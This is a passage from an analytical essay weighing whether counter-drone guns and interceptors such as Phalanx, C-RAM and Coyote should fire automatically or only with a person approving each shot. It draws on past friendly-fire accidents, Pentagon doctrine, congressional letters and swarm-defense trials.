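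Crews can also keep the gun from firing in certain directions. During training at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, instructors confined two guns to narrow arcs to protect nearby soldiers, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors*. A base could block the arc over a hospital or a runway approach in the same way. This would leave a gap in the defense, and an enemy who found it could send drones through.

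The third safeguard is information about friendly aircraft. The Pentagon's test office described C-RAM as a way to combine the air and ground pictures, so that a base commander could attack incoming rounds without hitting friendly aircraft. The Army's C-RAM units have Sentinel radars, which can send IFF queries, and their command software receives a shared picture of the airspace. A naval gun on the open ocean needs less of this information, because fewer friendly aircraft fly low and close to the ship.

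### Who approves C-RAM's fire

Published descriptions of C-RAM appear to contradict each other. The Army's 2022 manual describes the gun's radar as providing "autonomous target detection and engagement," which suggests that no person has to approve an engagement. But *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012), an article in the Army's Fort Sill newspaper, describes the system as identifying incoming munitions "with a human operator certifying the target."

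Both descriptions can be true, because one concerns what the gun can do and the other how soldiers use it. Raytheon's briefing lists "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated operation" as options for the land-based gun. The Pentagon's test office described C-RAM as giving base commanders the option to attack incoming fire. In the Army manual, the command software sends "engagement commands" to the gun, so a decision made elsewhere can control when it fires. At one stage, crews divided the work this way, with soldiers running an engagement operations cell that oversaw the airspace and sailors operating and maintaining the guns.

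The evidence suggests that the C-RAM gun can fire by itself, but that the Army's practice, at least as of 2012, was to have a person certify the target. The manual's description of the gun does not require a person to issue each engagement command, so commanders may still be free to choose the automatic setting.

This weakens part of the case for automatic fire. Its supporters cite C-RAM as proof that bases, like ships, already rely on automatic guns, but the better evidence indicates that a trained person can approve a C-RAM shot within the few seconds that a mortar round is in the air. C-RAM does not establish that a person could do the same against drones, because a mortar round is much easier to certify. A shell follows a ballistic arc that no airplane flies, so the operator mainly has to confirm that the track is real and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

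Watching the system also takes people. Soldiers and sailors kept C-RAM on alert around the clock at Victory Base Complex in Baghdad, according to the U.S. Army's *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond*. Automatic mode would not reduce that burden much if a commander took supervision seriously, because someone would still have to stay awake and be ready to stop the gun.

### Missiles and drones in combat

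On January 30, 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen toward the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), which commands US forces in the Middle East, announced the shootdown without naming the weapon. A senior defense official then confirmed to Navy Times that the ship had used Phalanx, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, says this was the gun's first use in that conflict.

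Gravely is good evidence for keeping a last layer of defense that works in seconds. The official would not explain why the crew had used Phalanx when the ship carried missiles with a longer range. But the missile got within Phalanx's range, so a defense that relied only on long-range interception would have failed. The incident is weaker evidence for automatic mode, because neither CENTCOM nor the official disclosed which mode the crew had selected.

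Guns have also been useful against drones. The Royal Navy destroyer HMS Diamond fired both guns and missiles and brought down seven drones during a large Houthi attack on January 9, 2024, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer*. On land, C-RAM shot down drones heading for a compound at Baghdad airport, according to Army Recognition.

The Army has changed its training to match. In 2022, its manual presented the land-based Phalanx as a weapon against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. By August 2025, the annual gunnery program also covered drones, according to CENTCOM's *5-5 ADA (31st ADA BDE) C-RAM Live Fire Exercise* (2025), which shows air defense soldiers firing the gun at Fort Bliss, Texas. These examples show that the gun can hit drones, but whether it should select drones as targets without a person's approval depends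 more on how reliably its criteria distinguish them from other things in the air.

### Two accidents and a shot that never came

The Silkworm attack of 1991 also produced the best-known case of Phalanx hitting a friendly ship. As the missile approached, Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips meant to lure missiles away. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in what Military Wiki calls "automatic target-acquisition mode." The gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit Missouri. Nobody was hurt, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile.

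On this account, automatic mode was the cause, since the gun picked the wrong object without a person choosing it. The account comes from a volunteer-edited encyclopedia rather than a Navy inquiry, so its description of the mode deserves some caution. It also does not explain how a cloud of drifting strips passed a test for fast, approaching objects, which it should have failed. Both ships were using sensible defenses, but one defense set off the other, and supervisors watching a single gun may not foresee that kind of interaction.

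The second accident had a different cause. On June 4, 1996, during a live-fire exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri's Phalanx hit a US Navy A-6E Intruder instead of the target the plane was towing. Both aviators ejected. A Japanese navy official initially suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

Japan's investigation blamed the gunnery officer for ordering the gun to fire before anyone contacted the airplane to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to catch the mistake, The Virginian-Pilot reported in *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The investigators did not identify automatic mode as the cause. If anything, the accident is evidence against assuming that a human order makes a shot safe, because an officer gave the order in clear weather, during a planned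 exercise, when everyone knew the friendly airplane was there.

Leaving the gun in manual mode also carries a risk that neither accident shows. In May 1987, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said that Phalanx had been in manual mode and that he could not switch it to automatic in time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*.

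In the Los Angeles Times article *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, sources said that the gun would have worked in automatic mode and that its radar should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. Brindel said he had received no such warning. Automatic mode might have saved the ship if the radar had tracked the missile and the alarm had failed or gone unnoticed, but not if the radar had missed the missile altogether. For supporters of automatic fire, Stark is the most persuasive case because it shows how a gun that needs a person to fire it can fail when the crew does not realize the ship is under attack.

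### How well the precedent fits drones

The case so far rests mostly on missiles and mortar rounds, and drones differ from both in ways that affect the decision to fire. The times below are calculated from the speeds, and the quadcopter's speed is an illustrative round number.

| Incoming object | Speed (miles an hour) | Time to cover the last mile | Harmless or friendly things that move similarly |
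|---|---|---|---|
| Silkworm missile | about 700 | 5 seconds | Fast jets at low altitude |
| Shahed-type drone | 120 | 30 seconds | Light airplanes, helicopters |
| Small quadcopter | 40 | 90 seconds | Birds, friendly quadcopters |

The argument from reaction time is much weaker for a single Shahed than for a missile. C-RAM operators have certified targets in less than the thirty seconds available against a Shahed, so a person could approve the shot and still leave the gun time to fire. The extra time also makes supervision more meaningful, because the operator can look at the track before deciding whether to stop the gun. This is awkward for supporters of supervised fire, because a target slow enough for an operator to stop a mistake is often slow enough for the operator to approve the shot in the first place.

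They have two good replies. The first is that several drones may come at once, with little warning. A quadcopter that rises from behind a building 300 yards away arrives in about 15 seconds, and four of them from different directions would leave a single operator very little time for each. The second reply, which follows from Stark, is that even with a full minute to respond, a crew may be tired, distracted or looking at the wrong screen, and an automatic gun would still defend the base. On this view, the main benefit of automatic mode against drones is protection against human inattention, more than faster reaction.

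Identification is the bigger problem. Very few harmless objects fly straight at a ship at 700 miles an hour just above the waves, so a missile's motion alone is strong evidence of hostility, while a drone's motion is much weaker evidence. If the crew sets the minimum target speed high enough to exclude birds, it also excludes quadcopters, but a setting low enough to include quadcopters may also admit birds and friendly drones. Hovering drones are harder still, because a radar that finds targets by their movement may discard them along with the background.

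The Navy ran into part of this problem when it adapted Phalanx to slower targets. For use against boats and slower, low-flying aircraft, it gave the Block 1B version an infrared camera that lets an operator identify targets by sight, according to Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS*. The upgrade shows that the gun can handle slower objects, but it also suggests that motion was no longer enough to identify these targets and that a person's view of them had become more valuable.

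C-RAM's main filter also works poorly against drones. Mortar rounds can't change course, so software can predict where they will land and ignore those that will miss. A drone flying past the base may be headed elsewhere, or it may be about to turn toward the fuel tanks. Waiting until it turns inward gives up some of the time that automatic fire was supposed to save, but firing at anything that might turn would mean firing at much of the friendly traffic around a busy base.

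Ammunition is another limit. Later naval models of Phalanx carry 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire at the higher rate. The War Zone's *Centurion's Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets* estimates that the land version holds enough for five to nine engagements, and says it is poorly suited to large simultaneous attacks. Crews would be most tempted to use automatic mode in such an attack. An automatic gun could use up its ammunition on decoys or birds before the dangerous drones arrived, although a hurried operator might do the same.

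The precedent fits best where a drone behaves most like a missile and the airspace is nearly empty. If a desert base expected a night raid by Shaheds, its commander could allow automatic fire for ten minutes on anything within a mile that was flying faster than 80 miles an hour, below 1,000 feet and directly toward the base. Birds and most quadcopters would fall outside those limits, and a person would have to approve any shot at them. But a friendly helicopter carrying wounded soldiers back to the base could meet all the criteria. The commander would have to keep all friendly aircraft out of that airspace or make sure the crew switched the gun to manual before the helicopter came within range.

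## The case for a person authorizing each shot

People who want someone to authorize every shot worry about cases like a helicopter carrying wounded soldiers. An officer who had heard the evacuation request over the radio ten minutes earlier would know what the aircraft was, even if its track matched the gun's targeting criteria.

People on a base learn much of such information informally. A neighboring unit might call to say that it is testing a quadcopter that afternoon, or a guard might recognize the crop duster that flew past at the same hour yesterday. A person authorizing the shot can take either fact into account even if nobody anticipated it, but engineers could add it to the software's criteria only if they knew beforehand that it would matter.

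A person who authorizes a shot can also answer for it. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" whatever automated tools they use, NDTV reported. A commander remains responsible when a gun fires automatically, but mainly for settings chosen hours earlier. When someone approves each shot, investigators can ask what that person saw and why the track seemed hostile, as Japan's investigators could after the Yuugiri accident.

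The argument is strongest where holding fire carries little risk. Suppose a quadcopter hovers near a base in Virginia in peacetime. Waiting may let the drone's owner take some photographs, while firing at the wrong object may kill people in an airplane or on the ground. A weapon that needs approval does not fire when its operator is unsure, distracted or cut off. That default is usually right in a case like this, though it may have led to deaths aboard USS Stark.

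### What officials, a senator and campaigners want

Officials, legislators and campaigners have argued that humans should make decisions about force, but most of their demands would not require a person to approve each shot at a drone.

Pentagon officials say the military already practices human control. In June 2026 an unnamed official told Bloomberg News that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions." The official was answering questions about AI in targeting generally, and the statement did not mention drone defense. "Critical operational decisions" could also include a captain's decision to switch Phalanx to automatic but not the individual shots that follow.

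The official's assurance is also weak evidence that the practice will last. The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV, the doctrine treats human-in-the-loop systems as current practice but adds that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

On June 12, 2026, a week after Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that he feared a hasty rewrite would strip out safeguards (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He was concerned about alliances as well as lives, arguing that if an American weapon killed a host country's civilians or soldiers, that country might restrict US bases or overflights. Adversaries would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

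Gallego put six questions to Hegseth and asked for answers by June 26. In two of them, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation by adversaries. An enemy might manipulate a drone defense by flying a drone close behind a host country's police helicopter, hoping that an automatic gun will hit both. A person checking the track might notice the helicopter, but may do no better than the software if the enemy has corrupted the data on the screen.

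Gallego does not mention counter-drone weapons in the letter or ask that a person approve each shot. He objected to changes that would curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment, and a well-tested automatic gun with a working stop control would not obviously curtail it. His concerns bear more directly on testing and review than on who authorizes each shot.

In its 2023 critique of the directive, Human Rights Watch called for a treaty and national laws to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control," along with all autonomous weapons that target people. It prefers "control" to the directive's "judgment" because control covers the physical act of preventing harm as well as the thinking behind it. It also objected that the directive does not specify who decides which level of judgment is "appropriate," and that officials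 can waive senior review. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo that review.

The group conceded, however, that the directive's exemption for local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks "may be legitimate." That exemption covers the supervised base guns that opponents of automatic fire would most like to restrict. The case for having a person approve each shot at a drone therefore can't rely heavily on the campaign against autonomous weapons, and depends instead on what that approval achieves in practice.

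### How crews decided in Iraq and Syria

The most detailed public account of that practice comes from the 2nd Brigade of the Army's 10th Mountain Division, which defended coalition bases in Iraq and Syria from August 2023 to April 2024. Militias attacked those bases more than 170 times with drones, rockets and missiles. According to the Modern War Institute, each base made its engagement decisions in a defense operations center, a hardened command post linked to several radars and surveillance aircraft.

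A report of a suspicious track gave its bearing, altitude, range and speed. These numbers helped the crew rule out birds, balloons and friendly aircraft, since only certain aircraft can fly at 30,000 feet and a very slow object can't be a fixed-wing drone. A battle captain, the officer running the operations center, then identified the track and chose a weapon. The captain had more information about the surrounding situation than the software did, but most tracks first appeared beyond visual range, so the captain usually had to rely on electronic data and often couldn't check the target independently.

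Teams of nine or more people also helped the battle captain by watching the radars, checking that the airspace was clear, and keeping in touch with the rest of the base and with higher headquarters. The captain therefore had much more support than a lone operator approving shots at a console would have. The Modern War Institute doubts that units could keep teams of this size together in a larger and more mobile war.

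The attacks came slowly enough for people to decide when to fire. The brigade's senior enlisted soldier recalled in Task & Purpose's *An Army brigade’s trial by fire against Iranian drones* that one drone would typically fly in, followed by another 10 to 20 minutes later. The brigade commander remembered more than 90 drones shot down in 115 engagements. This suggests that a defense organized around a battle captain's decisions can stop most drones when they arrive one or two at a time. However, the bases also had C-RAM guns capable of automatic fire, so the tally doesn't establish that a person approved every shot.

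Some of the failures had nothing to do with approval. The drone that injured the senior enlisted soldier in October 2023 never appeared on the base's radar, so neither a person nor an automatic gun relying on that radar could have engaged it. Terrain or the aircraft around an airfield hid other drones until they were seconds away. Waiting for approval is most dangerous in those cases, but a mistaken automatic shot is also most likely, because friendly aircraft may be close by.

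Early versions of the radar software made the delay worse because operators needed up to fourteen mouse clicks to examine a suspicious track and launch a countermeasure. The Modern War Institute considers this a potentially deadly flaw against a swarm. But most of those clicks probably did little to help operators judge the target. If engineers cut the sequence to two clicks, one to select the track and one to approve the shot, a person would still make the decision and the crew would recover much of the lost time.

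### The software that carries the order

The Army's LIDS, which fires the Coyote interceptor, uses Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2) as its main command software. FAAD C2 handles engagement operations, aircraft avoidance and friendly-fire prevention for Coyote launches, according to SRC's *LIDS Family of Systems Brochure*. Northrop Grumman, which makes the software, says in *Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control* that it also combines tracks from several sensors and provides tools to help operators decide.

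The software that gives an operator a combined picture of the airspace also carries the order to attack. During a live-fire demonstration at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, FAAD C2 merged tracks from several services' sensors and sent out engagement orders, according to Shephard Media's *FAAD C2 demonstrates counter-drone interface*. "Engagement order" could mean that the software passed on a person's decision or that it generated the order itself. Public descriptions are also vague about what the operator presses to launch a Coyote and whether the software would block a launch toward a friendly aircraft. The experience in Iraq and Syria is better evidence that people made the decisions than anything in the manufacturers' material.

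The operators' backgrounds also matter. Air defense soldiers operate LIDS, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Army has also bought counter-drone equipment for soldiers with other specialties. Some of the 10th Mountain Division's most successful drone defenders were field artillery soldiers who learned air defense at Fort Drum, New York, and in Kuwait. In the U.S. Army's *10th Mountain Division Soldiers earn 'Ace' status for counter-drone defense*, one of them recalled not knowing what he was doing at first, then improving after a couple of days of constant practice. His record shows that newcomers can learn to shoot down drones. It is harder to measure whether they learn as quickly when to hold fire, because the Army counts kills more readily than correct decisions not to fire.

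### Judging a threat over a US base

Guidance that Hegseth signed in December 2025 now governs bases inside the United States. Under the previous policy, the military could shoot down a drone near a base only if the drone posed a "direct threat," according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones*. The new guidance lets commanders judge a threat on the "totality of circumstances," according to the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*. In ordinary legal usage, the phrase means weighing all the facts together rather than looking for a single decisive one. A commander might consider the drone's route, the time of night, whether a similar drone came last week and whether the operator is a teenager in a parking lot.

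Such a standard supports the case for human approval because it would be very hard to turn into preset speeds and headings. The same is true of the federal statute that permits "reasonable force" against drones threatening certain military facilities. The Department of War says it "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria" because it wanted to trust commanders and give them flexibility.

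But flexibility can also lead to more shooting. The guidance removed the rule that confined defensive action to the area inside a base's fence line, and it counts unauthorized surveillance of a protected facility as a threat. Commanders can still wait while a quadcopter takes photographs, but a less cautious commander now has firmer grounds for bringing it down, possibly over someone else's property.

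The published summary also does not specify who at a base must approve a shot. The wider delegation of authority it describes concerns which facilities and assets qualify for protection. Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own installations, and those procedures presumably name who may authorize an engagement. Different bases could therefore give the decision to people of quite different rank and training.

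Before the change, human discretion caused problems mostly because people did too little. The Pentagon's inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations exposed to drones, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*. Inspectors visited ten sites where drones had intruded and found leaders confused about which facilities the rules covered, Task & Purpose reported. People who doubt their authority to act may let a dangerous drone pass. Clearer guidance can fix much of this problem without taking the decision away from them.

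### Whether operators know their systems' limits

A person's approval of a shot means little if they don't know when the software tends to be wrong. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that people need a robust understanding of a military AI system's operating limits to exercise judgment over it. He expects them to gain that understanding through development, testing and training, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

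On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects, including systems that automatically identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, as reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 "responsible AI" guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

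The answer about monitoring is the most troubling for drone defense. Enemies change their drones often, so software that identified them well in March may do badly by September. If nobody monitors the software's performance, the operator will keep trusting it.

The survey can't support much more than that. It covered ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon, and neither KJZZ nor Military Times explains how GAO chose them or identifies a counter-drone system among them. The officials were describing their own work and may have been too generous. Some projects were at an early stage, when it may be normal not to have settled on a monitoring plan, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. It is also slightly unclear who answered, because Military Times refers to ten Pentagon "components" and KJZZ to ten officials.

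GAO found from records that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and that the department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These gaps make it more likely that operators will receive poorly understood software, though they do not show that Coyote crews have received any.

### When approval becomes a formality

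Critics of shot-by-shot approval argue that, under time pressure, the person may simply accept whatever the software recommends. Suppose the software labels a track hostile and recommends firing a Coyote interceptor, and the operator has eight seconds to respond. The operator sees the same data the software used and has no time to call the control tower. Refusing would mean overruling the software on a hunch and risking the lives of everyone at the base, so almost anyone would approve. The approval would then add delay but very little judgment, and the operator would take the blame for a decision the software had effectively made.

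This objection is serious because it undermines both the argument from context and the argument from responsibility. The Pentagon's own targeting doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight," and the record of friendly fire is relevant to how often crews defer to their machines. But the objection is mainly about rushed decisions, so it applies to an operator with eight seconds and hardly at all to a battle captain with a team of nine and ten minutes between drones. Over a US base in peacetime, the crew can often take even longer.

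Human approval can also be made faster while still leaving the decision to a person. A commander can delegate authority to the battle captain, so that nobody has to call a distant headquarters while a drone approaches, though the battle captain may have a narrower view of friendly air traffic. The battle captain can also approve firing on a whole formation with one decision, and under the directive this still counts as a person selecting the targets. But a friendly drone that strayed into the formation could be shot down with the rest because nobody examined it separately.

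A person can approve fire on a group of drones only after someone has seen the group. Opening a block of air to automatic fire in advance removes that requirement. The 10th Mountain crews rarely had reason to go that far, since most of the drones they faced came in ones and twos. But Russia has launched dozens at Ukraine in a single strike, and the Modern War Institute warns that a unit in a major war could face as many attacks in a few days or less as the brigade handled in months.

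## The case for wider autonomy against massed drones

The largest drone attack on the 10th Mountain Division's bases consisted of five Shaheds that came 15 minutes apart, according to *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report by Pettyjohn and Campbell for the Center for a New American Security. A battle captain could deal with each drone before the next appeared. Supporters of wider autonomy worry about attacks in which 20 drones arrive in a single minute, when the time a person takes to approve each engagement could determine how many get through.

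The proposal goes beyond a single automatic gun with a crew beside it, because software would fire all the base's weapons within limits a commander set. Operators could still halt the firing, but nobody would look at each drone before the software fired at it.

### How many drones one person can approve

As an illustration, suppose a radar detects a drone 1.5 kilometers away, flying at 40 meters a second (about 90 miles an hour). The drone will arrive in 37.5 seconds. If tracking and identification take 10 seconds and the weapon must fire at least 10 seconds before the drone would arrive, 17.5 seconds remain for a decision. If an approval takes 8 seconds, a person has time to approve the shot and take a second look.

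Suppose 20 drones arrive within 60 seconds and operators have only that minute to approve the shots. At eight seconds per approval, one operator can approve seven shots, which leaves 13 drones unengaged. Three operators can approve 21, which is just enough if they never hesitate or pick the same drone. At nine seconds per approval, three operators can approve only 18.

The weapons may be much faster than the operator. Two guns that each need six seconds per drone could engage all 20 in that minute, but they would be idle for about two-thirds of it if one operator had to approve each shot. The main argument for wider autonomy is that the base has already paid for guns that can stop the raid, but the approval step keeps them from firing fast enough.

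Earlier detection helps because the operator can start before the first drone gets close. In the table, the 20 drones are evenly spaced over the 60 seconds, and the other assumptions are unchanged. The second column shows the time added to the minute the operator already had.

| Detection range | Time available to approve each drone | Drones one operator approves in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km | 17.5 seconds | 9 |
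| 3 km | 55 seconds | 14 |
| 4.8 km | 100 seconds | 20 |

At 4.8 kilometers, or about three miles, one operator can keep up with the whole raid. This weakens the case for wider autonomy, because a better radar would solve the problem without changing who decides. But the operator has to work for 160 seconds without a break, and every track has to be a real drone. If the radar showed one false track for each drone, and dismissing it also took eight seconds, the operator would have time to approve only about ten engagements.

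Approving drones in groups also helps. If an operator needs 15 seconds to check a group of five, four groups take one minute. With detection at 1.5 kilometers, however, the fifth drone in a group appears almost 13 seconds after the first, so waiting for the complete group leaves less than five seconds to approve it. Detection at three kilometers leaves enough time for all four groups. Group approval therefore works best for a base that can already detect drones at long range, or against drones that fly close together.

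### What the software would decide

For each drone it tracks, the software would estimate when the drone will reach something valuable, which weapons can hit it before then and how many shots each weapon has left. It would assign a weapon, make sure no other weapon is wasting a shot on the same drone, fire, check the result and reassign the drone if it is still flying.

People find it difficult to assign weapons to drones because the choices affect each other. An operator might send the last interceptor at the nearest drone, then find that the next drone is beyond the gun's range. With four weapons and 20 drones, there are more than a trillion ways to assign one weapon to each drone. Software can't check them all in time either, but it can compare many good ones in a fraction of a second.

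Choosing the weapons and authorizing the attack are separate tasks, though. Software could propose a plan for all 20 drones and wait for an operator to approve it with one button press. That would keep most of the benefit of automatic pairing, and the weapons would remain semi-autonomous if the drones formed a discrete group. The dispute over wider autonomy is about what the system should do if five more drones appear after the operator approves the plan.

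Under wider autonomy, the software would add drones as targets if they met the commander's criteria. Such a system would probably fit the directive's local-defense exemption if it protected a staffed base and an operator could stop it, but a system that defended a whole province would be much harder to call local.

### Arguments from analysts and the Pentagon

Pettyjohn and Campbell supply much of the evidence for faster engagement, but they don't go as far as this proposal. They want AI to speed up identification and engagement, and they argue that software must help choose weapons when drones arrive with cruise and ballistic missiles. They do not recommend that the Pentagon drop human approval.

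The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further, saying that US forces may need completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI, according to Bloomberg's report as carried by NDTV. Both reasons apply to a drone raid. But the passage comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting in general, so it is a forecast and does not permit any base to open fire automatically. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

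The most ambitious argument comes from *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The paper argues that the decisive part of a modern weapon is the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and directs the drones or guns. It contends that people can't process as much data or make decisions as quickly as such warfare will demand.

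Bondar and Mande would also have the directive define this software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without an operator. For example, a base's command software might pick a drone and send a firing order to a gun that can't choose targets itself. An official who looked only at the gun might call it semi-autonomous, but under their proposal the software would count too. The directive's current wording arguably covers the software already, because it concerns who selects the target. The proposal would bring more systems under the directive while the military gave those systems more freedom to act.

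The paper's evidence that operators have become too slow is weaker. It cites Russia's launch of about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day, but those were spread across Ukraine. The load on one crew depends on how many drones reach one place at once, and the paper has no timing data to show this. Bondar and Mande are also inconsistent about the competition, writing first that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and then that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

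Their advice is more cautious than their forecast. They want the military to experiment with autonomy in its own exercises, measure where the software fails, and gradually expand its role, with a single organization leading the work. Hegseth has since announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), though a new command does not by itself change who may fire.

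### Where people have slowed the defense

The clearest combat example is the October 2023 attack by two drones on al-Tanf, a US garrison in southern Syria. The base's procedures required the crew to identify a drone visually before engaging it, which took too long, and the first drone hit the base. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the crew acted with more urgency against the second drone and destroyed it. A soldier from the brigade said that waiting to see a drone on camera meant watching it until it crashed.

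The 10th Mountain's crews solved much of this problem by switching to procedural identification. They treated an object as hostile if its speed, height and course matched those of known enemy drones and no US aircraft should have been there. A soldier still decided whether to fire. Supporters of wider autonomy can fairly ask what that soldier adds, since software could apply the same checklist much faster. The best answer is that the soldier may know something that isn't on the checklist.

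Even with the new rule, crews did everything by hand. They had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and engage a drone. At 30 seconds per drone, a crew handling 20 in turn would take ten minutes. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that this one-at-a-time process will fail against larger attacks, which seems right. But the times cover the whole sequence, including clicking through clumsy menus, so we can't tell from them how much of the delay came from the decision itself.

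Ships' crews have worked faster. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney said many engagements in the Red Sea lasted 9 to 20 seconds. His figures don't separate the crew's decisions from the work Aegis did automatically, but they suggest that a well-designed system and a practiced crew can save a great deal of time before anyone has to consider removing the requirement for crew approval.

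### Trials against 40 drones

The Pentagon's largest publicly described trial of defenses against drone swarms took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona from June 3 to 28, 2024. The Joint Counter-Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Office ran the trial and chose nine systems from eight companies, according to Lacdan's *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration* (2024). Testers planned to launch 50 drones at each system, but weather and unreliable target drones reduced the average to a little over 40, according to the U.S. Army transcript *Media Roundtable on JCO Industry Day Demo #5* (2024).

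The raid was designed to be difficult, with jets, slower propeller drones and rotary-wing drones converging from all directions, some in waves. Evaluators compared the systems by counting how many drones came within 500 meters. A drone flying at 40 meters a second covers that distance in 12.5 seconds, so once it is that close, an operator has time for one eight-second approval and little else.

The companies advertised AI or other software that ranked targets so the system could deal with the most urgent first. Colonel Mike Parent of the joint office told reporters that no single type of weapon could have defeated the raid. He would not disclose how many drones each system stopped, or whether any stopped more than half. Janes reported that all eight companies proved they could track and engage several drones at once, a much lower standard than stopping 40.

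The Yuma results therefore support the claim that large raids strain the whole defense, but they don't isolate approval as the cause, because the joint office compared one company's system with another's. To measure the effect of approval, testers would need to send the same raid against the same system twice, once with an operator approving each shot and once in automatic mode. They would also need to include friendly drones in the raid, since otherwise automatic mode would look better than it is.

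In 2026, US Africa Command tested defensive drones against coordinated attackers in an experiment called Curtain Call. According to Army Recognition, software took on more of the detection, tracking and coordination, while operators remained responsible for authorizing engagements.

For still larger attacks, the evidence comes from tabletop exercises. Pettyjohn and Campbell ran one set 42 days into a war over Taiwan. Three teams of planners faced scripted attacks, including one by about 220 small explosive drones and another that combined 35 larger drones with four cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. Pettyjohn and Campbell concluded that defenders would need AI to coordinate their fire, but that even with AI, defenses that stop drones one by one would eventually run out of interceptors or fail to re-aim in time. They therefore favor microwave weapons, which can disable many small drones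 at once. The exercise gathered planners' judgments about an imagined war and did not measure how long people took to approve shots.

### Guns that aim themselves

The time problem is worst for guns with a very short range. On August 18, 2026, the Army tested a shotgun turret called Edda on a self-driving pickup truck at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Edda's microphones detect a drone, a camera system locks onto it, and the mount aims the gun, according to HotHardware's *US Army Tests Self-Driving Ford F-250 With Drone-Killing Shotgun Turret*. The gun can hit drones between 10 and 100 meters away. At an assumed 30 meters a second, a quadcopter would cross that zone in three seconds.

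An eight-second approval would be useless there unless the operator gave it before the drone came within range. For a gun like Edda, the practical choices are to approve the target while it is still approaching, to approve automatic fire in advance, or to accept that the gun will often fire too late. A shotgun also puts others at less risk than a missile does because it can't hit an airplane several kilometers away, though it can still hit a friendly drone or a nearby soldier.

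Military Times' *Airmen design AI-powered shotgun for last-ditch drone defense* (2026) describes another shotgun, Mantis, which a team of young airmen designed as a cheap last defense against drones. C4ISRNET's *Lifesaving and drone-killing tech from the Air Force Research Laboratory* (2026) calls what is apparently the same weapon "an autonomous shotgun." Neither label establishes that Mantis can fire without a person's consent, because journalists and manufacturers use both for guns that track and aim by themselves but leave firing to an operator.

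The same uncertainty applies to larger guns. Bullfrog puts an ordinary 7.62mm machine gun on a robotic mount with its own sensors, according to the news site Firstpost. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps has selected it for a mobile air defense system. Targeting people matters legally as well as ethically, because the directive's local-defense exemption would not cover an automatic mode that selected people.

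According to Northrop Grumman, its Raid Hunter, a 50mm gun still in testing, fires up to 200 rounds a minute, can use guided shells and is paired with AI-enabled command software (Szondy, *AI-guided chain gun fires steerable bullets to shred drone swarms*, 2026). Like Phalanx, any such gun could be semi-autonomous at one base and autonomous at another, depending on whether an operator or the software controls the trigger.

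Demand for guns is growing. The Air Force wants anti-aircraft guns to protect its overseas bases from drones and cruise missiles, according to Altman and Rogoway's *U.S. Air Force Seeks Anti-Aircraft Guns To Protect Its Overseas Bases* (2026). The Army has tested soldiers with ordinary shotguns as a control group for counter-drone technology, as Terrill reported in *The Army turns to an old standby to take down drones* (2026). Testers can use this baseline to judge whether computerized aiming is worth its cost. The tests would be even more useful if they also compared guns that need approval to fire with guns that don't.

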